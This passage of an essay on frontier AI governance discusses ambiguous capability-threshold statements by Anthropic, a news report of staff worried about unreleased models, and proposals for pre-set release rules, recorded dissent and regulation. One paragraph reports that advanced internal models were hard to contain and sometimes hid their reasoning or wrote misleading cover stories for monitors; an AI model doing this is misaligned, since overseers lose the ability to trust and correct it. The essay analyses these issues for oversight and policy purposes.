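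The threshold can also be met by progress that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two Anthropic documents. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a stock market filing the next day, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

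Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But the statements leave it unclear what Anthropic has to do. Under the July wording, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold, and that status can trigger an outside review or a delay. If the same wording still applied in November, a reader could argue that Mythos 5.2 wasn't highly capable and no commitment applied. Another could accept the same evidence but reply that Anthropic expected to have a highly capable model soon, and that the commitment for a company in the lead also covers models it "will imminently develop".

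### Staff who dispute the assurances

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

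The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If Anthropic's models did this, it bears directly on the company's claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But the article attributes this behavior to advanced internal models in general and doesn't say which company's models did it, how often, or in what tests.

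OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the account of the models' behaviour. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article contains no response from executives to the specific fear that they would put profit before safety.

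More than two dozen sources is a substantial number for a news investigation, and people inside the companies can see evidence that outsiders can't. But readers don't know how many of the sources were employees, how many worked with the models in question, or how many of their colleagues disagreed. Worried staff are also more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The article is strong evidence that serious disagreement exists inside the companies, but weaker evidence of how common it is or which side is right.

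Six days later, Amodei gave more details of Anthropic's delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved the start of training for its next leading model from November to January and was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. The delay shows that the company was willing to make some sacrifice, but it doesn't resolve the concern of staff who think nobody yet knows how to control such models.

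### Rules, dissent and named decision-makers

Developers could reduce the ambiguity about action by fixing more of their decision rules before they see the results. Heron's developer could publish the following rule before testing begins:

- If the whole confidence interval is below 60%, release Heron with ordinary monitoring.
- If the interval includes 60%, or the test is inconclusive, add the attack filter.
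- If the whole interval is above 60%, release Heron only to vetted customers until outside testers have failed to get past the filter.

If Heron scored 57%, with an interval from 47% to 67%, the rule would require the developer to add the filter, even if its staff disagreed about whether Heron was above the threshold. To avoid loosening the rule for convenience, the developer could also promise that any looser rule would apply only to the next model.

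The main drawback of tying thresholds to tests chosen in advance is that the tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious. Anthropic stopped doing so in 2024 for this reason, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A developer could partly address this by allowing exceptions and publishing a reason for each. Readers would then know when the company had departed from its rule, but would still have to judge whether the reason was good.

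Recording reviewers' dissent would help when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic already sends internal feedback on each Risk Report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then shares it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously flag possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. None of these practices requires the company to tell the public how many reviewers disagreed or why.

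A short public note could record, for example, that 12 people reviewed the decision to release Heron, three opposed it, and two of those three doubted the monitoring. Readers of an article like Mills's could then compare the number of anonymous sources with a known total. Staff might hesitate to object if colleagues could identify them, so the note should give reasons and numbers without names.

Companies should name the people who make release decisions, because only individuals can explain what convinced them. Anthropic's policy identifies its two decision-makers by position. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that each decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement" claiming to understand the system, the safety argument and the decision well enough to make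 it. Decision-makers would support this claim by showing that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

For Heron, an executive might write that she understands how the filter works but not why it fails on requests in some languages, and that this gap matters because the launch includes those languages. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI programming agent, and on a well-known argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They wrote such statements and devised tests of understanding, but they haven't yet given the tests to anyone. It is not known whether an executive under pressure to release a model would answer candidly.

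All of these proposals leave the final decision with the developer. Amodei's November post calls for a law that would change this. According to Mathur, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test leading models, and regulators could block a release, or internal training and use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Regulators would face the same ambiguous evidence and would need their own decision rules, but they wouldn't earn money from the release.
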